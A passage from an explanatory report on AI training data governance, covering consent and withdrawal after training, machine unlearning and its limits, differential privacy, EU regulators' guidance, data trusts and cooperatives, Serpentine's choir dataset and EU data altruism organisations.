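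Social licensing is a looser approach, in which a community negotiates the terms for reusing its data and revisits them over time. The term "social licence" comes from the mining industry, where it means that local people accept a project. It is not a licence in the copyright sense. The GovLab's *Reimagining Data Governance for AI* (2025) develops the idea for poorer countries, whose people often have little say in how AI developers use their data. A community first states its preferences with the help of a questionnaire. Sample legal clauses then turn these into terms for an agreement, and the last phase is enforcement.

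Patients at the clinic might say they would accept their data being used for medical research but not by insurers, and the clinic could put this in its contract with the laboratory. This is more flexible than a single vote. The GovLab concentrates on the first two phases and only suggests options for the third, enforcement, such as contracts, data trusts and community oversight. People who attend meetings may also have different views from those who stay at home, so it matters who speaks for the community.

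Both approaches could let a majority override people who object. Suppose the clinic has 4,000 patients, and a representative assembly of 100 members votes 80 to 20 to share the notes. That meets the 75% threshold, yet about 800 patients would probably have refused. Those patients may also have the most to lose, since someone with HIV may fear that the notes will reach an employer, while someone with mild hay fever risks little by voting "yes".

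Kyi and colleagues acknowledge the loss of individual choice. They suggest letting people opt out and holding separate assemblies for groups with particular concerns. An opt-out helps only people who hear about the decision in time, and silence would not count as consent under the GDPR. Kyi and colleagues therefore also consider having assemblies only recommend default settings, which each person can accept or change.

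Another solution would be to let the assembly reject a request or attach conditions, but not consent on a patient's behalf. The laboratory would then need both the assembly's approval and Inês's own agreement. A majority could still stop willing patients from donating, which would be a loss to someone with a rare disease who hoped the model would help. But it could not hand over the notes of a patient who objected.

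Inês's mother would still be exposed, because she is not a patient at the clinic and nobody would ask for her consent. The organisers could invite relatives to join the assembly, and the clinic could remove family histories before sharing the notes.

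## Can a contributor withdraw after a model has been trained?

Suppose Inês lets the clinic give her asthma notes to the laboratory for its general-purpose language model. A year after the model is finished, she changes her mind. EU law lets her withdraw her consent, but she could be asking the laboratory to stop using her notes in new work, delete the notes it has stored, remove what the model learned from them, or recall copies that other people already have.

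How far a contributor can withdraw after training depends on who holds the model's weights. A hosted model's weights stay on the laboratory's computers, where users send their questions, whereas anyone may have downloaded the weights of an open-weight model.

| Request | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Stop future use | Yes, the laboratory leaves the notes out of later training | Only in the laboratory's own work; others can keep building on the published weights |
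| Delete the stored notes | Yes, though back-ups may take longer | Yes, because the notes and the weights are separate files |
| Remove their influence from the weights | Yes, by retraining; quicker methods are unreliable | Only in a new version |
| Recall distributed copies | Rarely necessary for the weights, since nobody else has them | No, the laboratory can only ask people to delete them |

To do any of this, the laboratory has to know which notes are hers. According to *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the CNIL, France's data protection authority, a project need not keep identifying details just so that people can withdraw later, provided it told them this and they agreed. It would be better to give each donor a random code that only the clinic could link to a name.

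Stored data can be hard to delete. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) draws on answers from 764 organisations across Europe. Many had difficulty deleting data from back-ups, and some relied on weak anonymisation instead of deletion.

If the laboratory has shared the notes, it must normally tell the recipients that Inês wants them erased. The CNIL recommends keeping a record of downloads and including in the dataset's licence a duty to pass on erasure requests. A project that puts donated data on a public website without requiring registration will not know whom to tell.

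### What a model can reproduce

Removing the notes' influence matters most if the model can repeat them. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers extracted near-verbatim passages of books from companies' deployed models. It also reports that such tests generally undercount what a model has memorised. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work that reconstructed almost all of certain books from open-weight models.

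Larger models memorise more, and models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. Famous books are close to the worst case because copies and quotations of them are all over the internet, while the laboratory may have each of Inês's notes only once. Still, researchers have also extracted rare and sensitive text, and have bypassed the safeguards on hosted models to do it.

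According to the same summary, among similar languages, models tend to memorise more of the training text in those that have less of it. This should worry public projects, because donated data is most useful for these languages.

### Retraining in shards

The surest way to remove Inês's notes is to train a new model without them, but this takes a lot of computation. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed a method that takes less in *Machine Unlearning*, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training.

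Training is partly random, so the same data can produce many different models. Under a strict standard, unlearning succeeds only if each possible model is exactly as probable as it would have been if the laboratory had never used the notes.

The laboratory first divides its data into shards, keeping each person's notes in a single shard. It trains a separate model on each shard and combines the models' answers to each question by vote. When Inês withdraws, the laboratory retrains only the model whose shard contained her notes.

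With 20 equal shards, one withdrawal means retraining on 5% of the data. Suppose instead that 20 randomly chosen people withdraw before the laboratory next retrains. Each withdrawal has a 19 in 20 chance of missing any particular shard, so the expected number of affected shards is

20 × (1 − (19/20)²⁰) ≈ 12.8.

The laboratory would have to retrain about 13 of the 20 models, on 64% of the data. After 60 withdrawals it would have to retrain about 19, and sharding would save almost nothing. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests as shards.

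Slicing reduces the work further. The laboratory trains each shard's model in stages and saves the weights before each stage. If Inês's notes are in stage 40 of 50, the laboratory can restart from the weights it saved after stage 39. This takes extra storage but does not require smaller shards.

The method worked well on simple tasks. With 20 shards and 50 slices, processing eight deletions from a dataset of purchases was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, processing 39 deletions was only 1.36 times faster than full retraining. The share of photographs for which the right label was among the top five predictions fell by 19.45 percentage points, because each model was trained on too little data.

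Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the loss to about two points. This could suit the laboratory, which could train a general model on public text and use shards only for the donated notes, but the general model's training data would remain in every shard's model. Running 20 language models to answer each question would also be expensive. Recent work such as *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still applies the method to image classifiers.

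Even perfect removal of a contributor's data can reveal something about them. Suppose the clinic publishes the average age of ten patients, which is 40. Inês withdraws, and the published average for the other nine is 41. The total has fallen from 400 to 369, so Inês is 31. Someone who has versions of a model from before and after her withdrawal can try a similar comparison.

Withdrawals may also expose the data of contributors who stay. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) describes a task that a model can perform privately as long as nobody withdraws. After a few deletions, however, an attacker can reconstruct almost all the remaining data. This is a theoretical result about one task, but it is a good reason not to publish a new version of a model after every withdrawal.

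### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning tries to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model until it behaves as if it had never seen the notes. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use "unlearning" too loosely and should reserve it for methods that produce a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. Many techniques called unlearning only stop the model from disclosing something, and common tests score them higher for it.

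Some of these techniques change the instructions in the prompt, or the way software chooses words from the model's predictions. The original weights are still there, so anyone who has them can undo the change. Other techniques fine-tune the weights. Training normally reduces a model's prediction error, or loss. To make it forget a text, developers can increase the loss on that text instead, while trying to preserve everything else. They adjust the weights to increase

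average loss on the text to forget + λ × a score for unchanged behaviour on other text,

where λ sets how much the second part counts.

The easiest test is to ask the model about the text it was supposed to forget. Tougher tests try to recover the information, and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, describes three. Testers can store the weights at lower precision, which may erase the small changes that unlearning made. They can also fine-tune the model again to see whether the answers return (relearning), or examine its internal calculations for traces of the information.

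Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested five unlearning methods on the kind of facts a patient might want removed. They trained a model to memorise the birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number of 400 invented people, then made it unlearn some of these details.

After one method for making the model forget postcodes, it usually answered questions about them with nonsense. But Hu and colleagues recovered up to 97% of the forgotten postcodes by looking only at letters and digits and always choosing the one to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

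This works because unlearning can overshoot. Suppose a postcode contains a 7. Before unlearning, the model gives 7 a very high probability in that position. Unlearning then pushes that probability far below those of the other digits. A model that had never been trained on the postcode would be unlikely to give 7 such a low probability, so the low value reveals the digit.

The 97% figure is for postcodes under one method, and the model was deliberately trained to memorise them, so a note that the laboratory used once would probably be harder to recover. An attacker also needs the model's probabilities, which anyone can get from open weights but a host can hide. However, Hu and colleagues call their own attack simple and far from optimal. Storing the weights at lower precision recovered little private information in their tests, although it had recovered general knowledge in earlier research,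 so a method for removing data can pass one test and fail another.

Relearning is a particular problem for open-weight models, because people often fine-tune them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study that recovered more than 88% of the removed knowledge. In such tests, researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tune it on some of them, and check whether the others come back. If the others do come back, they were still in the weights, because the fine-tuning did not include them.

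Fine-tuning can even reverse unlearning by accident. *BLUR* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless text partly reversed unlearning, and that text closer to the forgotten material reversed more of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes the effect to the text's format instead. In its example, training on other facts about the same person in a different format did not restore the forgotten answers, but training on questions about other people in the same format did. If format is the cause, a hospital that fine-tuned the laboratory's model on its own patients' notes might restore what the model had unlearned from Inês's notes.

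How fast a model relearns a subject also indicates whether unlearning removed the knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a model that had unlearned a subject with one whose developers had filtered the subject out before training. When researchers trained both on that subject, the unlearned model caught up with a model trained on unfiltered data within 50 steps, while the filtered model took 350. Much of the knowledge was evidently still in the unlearned model.

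The best counter-evidence comes from *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which introduces a method called JensUn. With longer unlearning, the model still answered only 3% of the forgotten questions correctly after researchers fine-tuned it on either unrelated or more closely related data. In a harder test, it answered 5% correctly after 200 steps of relearning and 15% after 1,000. These results are much better, but the method's developers produced them, and Hu and colleagues did not include JensUn in their audit.

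All these experiments also begin with a known list of things to forget. Inês's asthma may appear in her doctor's notes, a referral letter and her brother's family history. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha and Allouah, 2026) studied this problem with songs and books. When the researchers chose the training text with the tests in mind, the models almost stopped reproducing the works requested for removal. But they also reproduced much less of other works nobody had asked to remove, and some models became less capable.

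Deleting Inês's notes at once could also make it harder to remove their influence from the model later, because most unlearning methods need the text that the model is supposed to forget. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) proposes saving other information during training so that the laboratory can delete the notes immediately. Retraining avoids this problem because it needs only the remaining data.

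### FlexOlmo and removable modules

Developers can also plan for withdrawal by training separate parts of a model on different contributors' data. The Allen Institute for AI did this with FlexOlmo, which is built from a public model and several modules called experts (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, *FlexOlmo*, 2025). A small component called a router chooses which experts process each token.

An organisation that wants to contribute downloads the public model and trains a new expert beside it, on its own computers. The public model stays frozen during training, so experts from different organisations learn to work with the same model and can later work together. The organisation then shares the expert but not the data. If it withdraws, the developers remove its expert and the matching part of the router, without retraining.

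Shi and colleagues compared a version with three added experts, for mathematics, code and educational text, with models trained on all the data together.

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Pooled data, same computing budget but half the data | 46.3 |
| Pooled data, same data but twice the computing budget | 51.5 |

Keeping the data apart therefore made performance modestly worse than that of a pooled model that could use all of it. A larger version, with seven added experts, averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, against 42.4 for the public model. This rise of about 24% is well below the 41% average improvement claimed in the paper. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on other tasks.

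Shi and colleagues tested the design with imaginary contributors, using collections of news, Reddit posts, academic papers and similar text in place of private data. The results show that the design works technically, but they don't show that hospitals could or would run the training themselves.

An expert can also leak the data used to train it. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 mathematical documents and gave the model the opening of each, with ten attempts to continue it. They counted a document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90% similar to the original. They extracted 1.6% of the documents from a model trained on the mathematical data alone and 0.7% from FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert. The rate was 0.1% for a public model not trained on the data, apparently because some openings have a predictable continuation. For private or sensitive data, they recommend adding differential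 privacy.

The main limitation for Inês is that the expert would belong to the clinic and be trained on the data of all 4,000 patients. To remove her notes, the clinic would have to retrain the expert without them or withdraw everyone's data. Training an expert for each patient is unrealistic because one person's notes contain far too little text. The clinic also could not recall copies of the expert that other people had downloaded.

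### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of training. Let D be the dataset with Inês's notes and D′ the same dataset without them, and let M be the training procedure, which is partly random. The procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of datasets that differ by one person and every set S of possible results,

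Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε, the privacy parameter, gives more protection.

When ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so including Inês's notes can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. If training without her notes had a 1% chance of producing a model that correctly predicted her medication, training with them could have at most a 2.72% chance. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that she had donated could become at most 73% sure either way after examining the model.

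Developers usually achieve this by capping each example's effect on the weights and adding random noise. For large models, they normally use a slightly weaker definition, which allows a small extra probability of exceeding the limit. The noise tends to reduce accuracy, especially for rare cases, so a model that protects a patient with a rare disease well may fail to learn what made their donation valuable.

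A donor's protection also depends on whether the guarantee covers each note or everything that person donated. If it covers a single note at ε = 1 and Inês donated three, the limit for all three together is a factor of e³, or about 20. A project that advertises differential privacy should therefore say which it covers.

Differential privacy does not undo Inês's participation, because her notes can still have some influence on the model. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that a model could not learn if nobody's data influenced it. The laboratory would still have used her notes, and it would still have to delete its stored copy if she asked. It also cannot add differential privacy to a model it has already trained.

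Nor does it stop a model from applying what it learned from donors to people who never donated, such as Inês's brother.

### What regulators say

In EU law, whether a contributor can withdraw after training depends largely on whether the model still contains personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that a trained model is not always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in its weights. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting training data about people, or of obtaining it by querying the model, is insignificant, considering all the means someone might reasonably use.

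Regulators have to judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. But the EDPB does not regard a model as anonymous if its developers fine-tuned it on someone's recordings to imitate their voice, or designed it to answer questions with personal data from its training. An AI copy made by fine-tuning a model on Inês's messages would probably not count as anonymous either. Erasing it could be simple, though, because a host can delete the whole copy, as Dennett's team did with DigiDan.

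If the laboratory's model is not anonymous, the CNIL says the right to erasure can apply to the weights as well as the dataset. It lets an organisation weigh the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure might cause against the cost of removing the data, so it does not always expect retraining. For example, the CNIL would in principle let a developer refuse a public figure's request to be erased from a large language model, but it expects a solution for someone who finds details of their own insurance settlement in a model's answers. Inês's medical notes are closer to the insurance case.

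An organisation normally has one month to respond to a request, and can take two more if the request is complex. The CNIL accepts periodic retraining that handles many requests together, with filters on the model's answers if retraining takes longer. It prefers filters that block personal data in general rather than a list of people who have objected, because the list could leak and strange gaps in the answers might reveal who was on it.

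Public projects may be freer than companies to refuse erasure requests. The right to erasure has an exception for scientific research, which, according to the EDPB, applies when erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one patient's data from a dataset of 4,000 patients would rarely do that, but it might if the patient were one of only five in the dataset with a rare disease.

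The EDPB also suggests several voluntary measures for developers who rely on legitimate interest. They could wait between collecting data and training on it, let people opt out without giving a reason, accept erasure requests even when the law does not require it, and let people report outputs that contain their data. A donation scheme could adopt all of these whatever its legal ground. The waiting period seems the most useful, because data withdrawn before training starts can be removed completely and easily.

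### What a scheme can promise

The CNIL's *AI and GDPR* says that people must be told when a model trained on their data might memorise it. A scheme that promises only that donors can "withdraw at any time" leaves out what they most need to know. If the laboratory hosts its model and can afford to retrain twice a year, an honest notice might read:

> You have 60 days to change your mind before we train on your notes. After that, you can still withdraw at any time. We will delete our stored copies, including back-ups, within a month and tell everyone we shared them with. We will not use your notes in later training. The current model may still contain traces of them until we replace it, which we do every six months. Until then, we will filter its answers for personal details, but the filter may miss some.

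The laboratory could make these promises only if it kept the rest of its training data, knew where every copy of the notes was, and had money for retraining. It should not promise that approximate unlearning will erase the notes. It could offer unlearning as an extra precaution while donors wait for the next version, provided it published the tests it had used.

If the laboratory meant to publish the weights, the notice would have to be blunter:

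> Anyone can download this model and keep it. If you withdraw after we publish it, we will leave your notes out of the next version and ask people to delete the old one, but we cannot make them do it.

The CNIL suggests using contracts to require users to switch to updated versions. This could work with a few hospitals that have signed an agreement, but not with people who download the model anonymously. A laboratory that hosts a model and later decides to publish it should therefore ask Inês again first, while it can still retrain without her notes.

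## Who can act for contributors as a group?

If Inês withdraws her asthma notes, the laboratory loses one of the 4,000 patients' records the clinic shared, so it has little reason to change its plans to keep her. If 1,000 patients threatened to withdraw together, the laboratory would risk losing a quarter of the data and would probably negotiate.

A group can also pay for help that would be too expensive for one person. Suppose a lawyer charges €3,000 to check the laboratory's contract. Inês would not pay that to protect a few pages of notes, but 4,000 patients could split the fee for 75 cents each. The group could also employ someone to read the laboratory's reports every year, long after most patients had forgotten donating.

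A data intermediary is an organisation that holds or manages data rights for contributors. Janssen, Cloete and Singh describe such organisations as attempts to rebalance power between the people the data is about and the third parties that use it.

A group's power depends on how hard its data is to replace, as well as on its size. A developer would find it hard to replace thousands of Portuguese asthma records, but could easily do without one group's holiday photographs. The intermediary also needs an income, and if developers pay it for every dataset it releases, it has a reason to approve requests that its contributors would refuse.

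### A trust, a cooperative or a contract

If the patients want somebody to deal with the laboratory for them, they could set up a data trust or a data cooperative, or sign a contract with an existing organisation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) treats these as tools for different purposes, to be chosen case by case.

In a trust, a trustee manages something for the benefit of others, called the beneficiaries. The Government of Canada's *Digital Content Governance and Data Trusts* explains that a data trust applies the same legal structure to data and the rights attached to it. For example, patients would set out how they wanted researchers to use their notes, and the trustee would have to pursue those aims.

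Trust law would also make the trustee put the patients' interests first. The trustee could not, for example, approve a bad deal in return for the laboratory paying for its offices, and the patients could sue if it did. Patients would not automatically get a vote, but the Ada Lovelace Institute notes that a trust can require regular input from the people who set it up, and a "civic" data trust replaces the single trustee with something more like a town council. In 2023, Chan and colleagues proposed a national data trust with the whole public as its beneficiaries, which would make such input much harder to organise.

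According to the Data Trusts Initiative, a data trust requires people to have rights over data about them that a trustee can hold, and those rights differ between countries. Trusts also come from English common law, so Portuguese patients could not simply copy an English one.

Inês's right to withdraw her consent protects her from a bad trustee, but it also weakens a good trustee's bargaining position, because the laboratory knows that the trustee cannot guarantee how much data will be left next year.

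In a data cooperative, the patients would own the organisation and choose who runs it, usually with one vote each. *Empowering Artists, Songwriters & Musicians in a Data Cooperative* (2019) compares such a cooperative to a credit union and says it has fiduciary responsibilities to its members, meaning it must act in their interests.

MIDATA is a Swiss health data cooperative whose members store their data on its platform, control who has access, and decide together how researchers may use it. The *Response to the UK Government Call for Evidence on Data Intermediaries* describes both MIDATA and Findata, Finland's health data intermediary, as successes. But Findata's mandate comes from the government, so it may serve researchers well without representing patients.

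A cooperative depends on its members taking part. If only 60 of the 4,000 patients vote, 31 of them can decide what happens to everyone's notes.

A contract is the simplest option. An existing organisation promises to manage the notes on certain terms, so the patients need neither trust law nor a new organisation. However, the organisation will normally owe them only what it has promised. If the contract does not mention conflicts of interest, the patients may have no remedy when the organisation accepts money from the laboratory.

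| | Data trust | Data cooperative | Contractual intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the representative owes contributors | Loyalty to their interests | Compliance with the cooperative's rules, and sometimes loyalty as well | What the contract promises |
| Who votes | Nobody, unless the trust's terms provide for it | Members | Nobody, unless the contract provides for it |
| Who can sue a bad representative | Beneficiaries | The cooperative, and sometimes members | Contributors who signed the contract |
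| Who can sue the laboratory for breaking its agreement | The trustee | The cooperative | The intermediary |

Whichever they chose, the patients would normally need their representative to enforce the agreement with the laboratory, because they would not have signed it themselves. Inês would keep her own rights under data protection law and could use them if her representative did nothing.

The patients could also combine these forms. For example, they could set up a cooperative whose contract with the laboratory expires every two years unless the members vote to renew it.

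### Fifteen choirs and an art gallery

Serpentine, a public art institution in London, has tested the contractual version with singers. A Serpentine report proposed a data trust for choir recordings and a new role of "data trustee" (The Art Newspaper, 2024). The proposal aimed to use a familiar example, a community choir, to show the public how simple a data trust can be.

The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst composed a songbook designed to produce good training data and travelled around the UK to record 15 choirs singing from it. At each session, eight soloists with their own microphones stood in a circle, surrounded by the rest of the choir. The artists then worked with IRCAM, a French music research institute, and engineers at Stability AI to train models for *The Call*, an exhibition that opened at Serpentine in autumn 2024.

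*My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) explains how the singers took part in decisions about the recordings. Serpentine formed a "Trusted Data Intermediary" from its own curators, legal experts and an independent data steward, Jennifer Ding, who was the main contact for the choirs. Ding held online meetings to explain how developers train a model and to find out at which stages the singers wanted more information or control. A survey and an online vote followed.

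The survey received over 100 responses from all 15 choirs. Only 4% of respondents were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model on the recordings for the exhibition, but over 25% were uncomfortable with people outside the project training one, a difference that a single "yes" to AI training would have hidden.

Ding and colleagues take the gap as a sign that openness about data practices can reduce distrust. That may be right, but the singers had also met the artists and sung their music, so they may have trusted people they knew. Everyone who answered belonged to a choir that had agreed to take part, and singers who disliked the idea may have stayed away.

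More than 92% of the singers wanted credit for their choir, while only 34% wanted it for themselves. This suits a collective arrangement, because a developer can easily credit 15 choirs. Many also disliked hearing their performances called "data", a word they found "dehumanising" and "disembodied", though others found it exciting.

Serpentine held the vote on Polis, an online tool where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and can add their own. Polis then groups people who vote alike. The vote began with 20 statements about who might use the recordings and for what. Thirty-seven people cast over 700 votes, and Polis sorted the voters into three groups. One group was fairly relaxed about sharing and reuse. The other two were more cautious and opposed public sharing and commercial use.

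The groups still largely agreed about sharing the dataset. About 90% of voters supported sharing it with users who comply with its licence. Around 80% were interested in sharing it for non-commercial purposes if users credited the choirs and released their own work on the same terms. Ding and colleagues concluded that a Creative Commons licence with attribution, non-commercial and share-alike terms would be a good fit.

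However, the 37 voters were a small minority of the hundreds of singers who took part in the recordings, and they probably cared more about the subject than the rest. The three groups averaged about a dozen people each. The vote was a good way to find out which terms might cause an argument, but it was weak evidence that the choirs had approved a licence. It was also advisory, since Ding and colleagues planned to use the results in negotiations with the AI developers.

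### The agreement and the mandate

Lawyers then turned the singers' preferences into two documents. The first is a Performance Rights Agreement between the singers and the intermediary. Singing a composed piece is a performance, so each singer has performers' rights in the recording. The agreement pools these rights so that the intermediary can license the recordings to others as a single collection. It also covers permitted uses and users, data security, credit and compensation.

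The second document, the Data Rights Mandate, lets the intermediary exercise soloists' data protection rights for them. A recording of a soloist with a microphone is personal data because the singer is identifiable, whereas one voice in a choir of 40 may be impossible to pick out. If a soloist's recording turned up in a stranger's dataset, for example, the intermediary could ask the stranger what they held and demand its erasure.

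Serpentine did not create a trust in the strict legal sense, and the title of its *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) puts the word in quotation marks. The intermediary's duties come mainly from the two documents. This matters because Serpentine commissioned the exhibition that needed the recordings and now also represents the people who made them. A law firm, AWO, advised on the singers' side, which helps, but a trustee with no stake in the exhibition would have been more clearly independent.

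The evaluation was not independent either. Ding was the data steward, co-led the experiment and is first author on the paper about it. The survey figures are still useful, but an outsider might have asked more directly whether the singers felt they had any real power.

### What happened to the recordings

The licence that Serpentine (2025) published in January 2025 is stricter than the Creative Commons licence the vote pointed to, which would have let anyone pass the recordings on and which Serpentine could not have revoked. Serpentine now agrees in writing with each user which recordings they may use and for how long, and it can revoke the permission. Users may not share the recordings or extract a soloist's voice from them, and they must keep the files in the UK or in a country whose data protection the UK considers adequate.

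Anyone who publishes a model trained on the recordings must still release it under the Creative Commons attribution, non-commercial and share-alike licence. This seems a sensible reading of a divided vote, because the cautious groups objected to public sharing of the recordings themselves.

The licence still has gaps. When it ends, users must delete the recordings, but the termination clause does not mention models trained on them. Serpentine can grant or refuse companies' requests to use the recordings commercially. The licence does not require it to ask the choirs first, though its agreement with the singers may. Users must also follow a code of conduct, but the licence has only a blank placeholder where the code's web address should be.

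Serpentine has offered outsiders only part of the collection, according to its undated *Dataset Card for UK Choral AI Dataset*. The full set has 483 recordings and takes up about 240 GB, but the card marks both complete versions "Unavailable". People who share their contact details can get a compressed 5.81 GB preview, and the card shows 21 downloads in a month. The card names SG Commerce Limited as the intermediary.

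The card also shows that a dataset can gain contributors after its terms have been agreed. As the exhibition closed, Serpentine invited members of the public to sing with one of the choirs and add a final session to the dataset. The card lists that session among the contributors. The survey and the vote were already over, so those visitors had presumably not taken part in either.

Future Art Ecosystems' *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training*, the project's own page, names participatory decision-making and legal constraints as the main challenges. The low turnout is one sign of the difficulty with participation. The documents show the legal constraints. Serpentine needed three separate instruments, for performers' rights, personal data and users, and could not rely on any single law to cover a recorded voice.

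It also took a lot of work. The project had a data steward, several curators, two law firms and academic partners for 15 choirs, all of whom knew exactly what they had recorded and when. Ding and colleagues ask how anyone could do this for datasets with many more contributors. A scheme with 100,000 donors could copy the documents fairly easily, but it would struggle to hold the same conversations with its donors.

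Even so, most singers who contribute to datasets get much less. Cotton, Holzapfel and colleagues warn in *Revising research practices for singing data collection* that people increasingly treat singing data as a freely available commodity, and urge researchers to consider how licences could protect singers' identity rights. Herndon and Dryhurst have meanwhile taken group singing to Düsseldorf, where visitors and local choirs sing together in *Starmirror*, an installation that is also a recording studio (Artdaily, *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst transform K21 gallery*, 2026).

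### Europe's recognised data altruism organisations

The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 tried to make intermediaries trustworthy by creating a legal status for organisations that handle data altruism. Data altruism is the EU's term for sharing data voluntarily and without reward for purposes of general interest. *Data altruism*, a page by the Czech telecoms regulator CTU, lists health care, climate policy, mobility, official statistics and scientific research among these purposes.

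An organisation that wants recognition must be a non-profit. CMS Law-Now's *The DGA is expected to spur on data altruism* (2024) explains that the organisation must also keep its data altruism work functionally separate from its other work to avoid conflicts of interest. If the tenants' non-profit applied, for example, the staff who decide who may use donated chats could not also be the staff who want those chats for its advice service.

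datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data portal, adds that the organisation must be open about its aims, activities, funding and use of data. People must give explicit and specific consent, which they can withdraw. The organisation then goes on a public register in its own country and another for the whole EU. USP's *Registration of a data altruism organisation in the Austrian register* explains that Austria's authority registers a successful applicant within 12 weeks, and that the registration is valid in every member state.

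Under the Act, as quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, contributors may receive compensation only for the cost of making their data available, so a scheme that gave people free use of a model in return for their data might not qualify.

None of these conditions gives contributors a vote. They protect people from an organisation that wants to profit from their data, but not from a well-meaning one that approves projects they dislike. An association or cooperative could add voting rights to its rules.

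### One entry in the register

On 30 March 2025, the European Commission's *Registro de la UE de organizaciones reconocidas de gestión de datos*, the Spanish version of its register, listed one organisation for the whole EU, the Associació Dades pel Benestar Planetari (DATALOG) from Barcelona. In July 2026, datos.gob.es described DATALOG as one of the pioneers on the list but named no other organisation.

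The Spanish government's *National Public Register of Recognised Data Altruism Organisations* lists DATALOG as registered on 5 February 2024. DATALOG, whose early backers included Pompeu Fabra University, works mainly with city data. Researchers can use this data to study problems such as energy poverty, transport and climate change.

People and organisations donate data through a service called MiDATALOG, which records their consent. DATALOG is also developing a browser that shows the data anonymised and grouped. Researchers could experiment with synthetic or anonymised data in a "sandbox", or use a secure environment to analyse real data without taking it off the server.

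If Inês lived in Barcelona, she could perhaps donate her electricity readings, and a researcher could compare them with thousands of others to find households that cannot afford heating. A secure environment suits this kind of study well, but it offers less protection if the researcher trains a model there and takes the weights away, because the weights may contain some of the readings.

### The missing rulebook

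The Act also required the Commission to write a rulebook that recognised organisations would have had to follow. According to CMS Law-Now, the rulebook was meant to ensure informed consent and a way to revoke it, set standards for security and interoperability, and prevent misuse.

The Commission abandoned the rulebook in May 2025. MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake* (2025) attributes the decision to low uptake and notes that only one organisation had registered. More than a year later, datos.gob.es still said that the Commission would develop the technical rules.

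In November 2025 the Commission went further with the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify several digital laws. It would repeal the Data Governance Act and move the rules on data altruism into the Data Act. The Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) gives the reasons in a text based on the Commission's proposal. It calls the rulebook, the planned European consent form and national policies on data altruism "unnecessary regulation", partly because the EDPB is already writing guidance on personal data in scientific research.

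That guidance would do only part of what the rulebook was meant to do. Data altruism covers purposes beyond research, such as better public services, and guidance on research does not set technical standards for moving data between organisations. The text also describes national policies as an obligation on member states, although the current Act says only that member states should be able to adopt them.

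The label would remain, but one EU register would replace the national ones. The authorities that award the label would have to be independent of the organisations they recognise. Governments could fund those organisations, provided they remained legally separate.

The rules would change more for other data intermediaries, the businesses that connect people who hold data with people who want it. They currently have to register, but registration would become voluntary because the Commission thinks the requirement has created unnecessary costs in a young market. They could also offer other services without a separate legal entity, as long as they kept those services functionally separate.

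In *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the European Parliament reports that its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal. In June 2026 the proposal was not yet law, and the Council's presidency was asking member states' representatives to approve a position for negotiations with the Parliament. EU leaders had called for a deal before the end of the year. The Data Governance Act stays in force until new rules apply.

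EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects to the changes. Its *Improvements needed on the Data Acquis-related parts of the Digital Omnibus* warns that people will share data with false confidence if the EU keeps a "trusted" label but weakens the duties behind it. It also argues that functional separation is harder to audit than legal separation, because auditors can check a company's accounts more easily than who talks to whom in an office. It complains that the Commission never worked out why so few organisations used the existing rules.

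The argument about separation applies mainly to commercial intermediaries, because data altruism organisations have only ever needed functional separation. The argument about the label is stronger for data altruism organisations. Contributors would lose no existing protection, since the rulebook never existed, but the label would have much less detail behind it than the Act promised.

### Why so few organisations registered

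A shortage of willing donors is an unlikely explanation. Most participants in the Swiss experiment agreed to donate their conversations, and compar:IA has collected hundreds of thousands of prompts. Neither project needed a recognised data altruism organisation.

This suggests a simpler reason, which is that organisations do not need the status. The Act's introductory text, also reproduced by Hannes Snellman, says that registration should not be a precondition for data altruism. A university can collect donated records without registering, and must follow the GDPR either way. According to the Spanish government's *Data Altruism Organisations*, a registered organisation may call itself recognised and use a common logo. This is a small benefit if few people know the logo.

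The work of registering may also have put some organisations off. A small charity would have to prepare an application, separate its activities and publish information about its funding. But the wait is only 12 weeks and many charities already publish accounts, so the burden matters mainly because the benefit of registering is so small.

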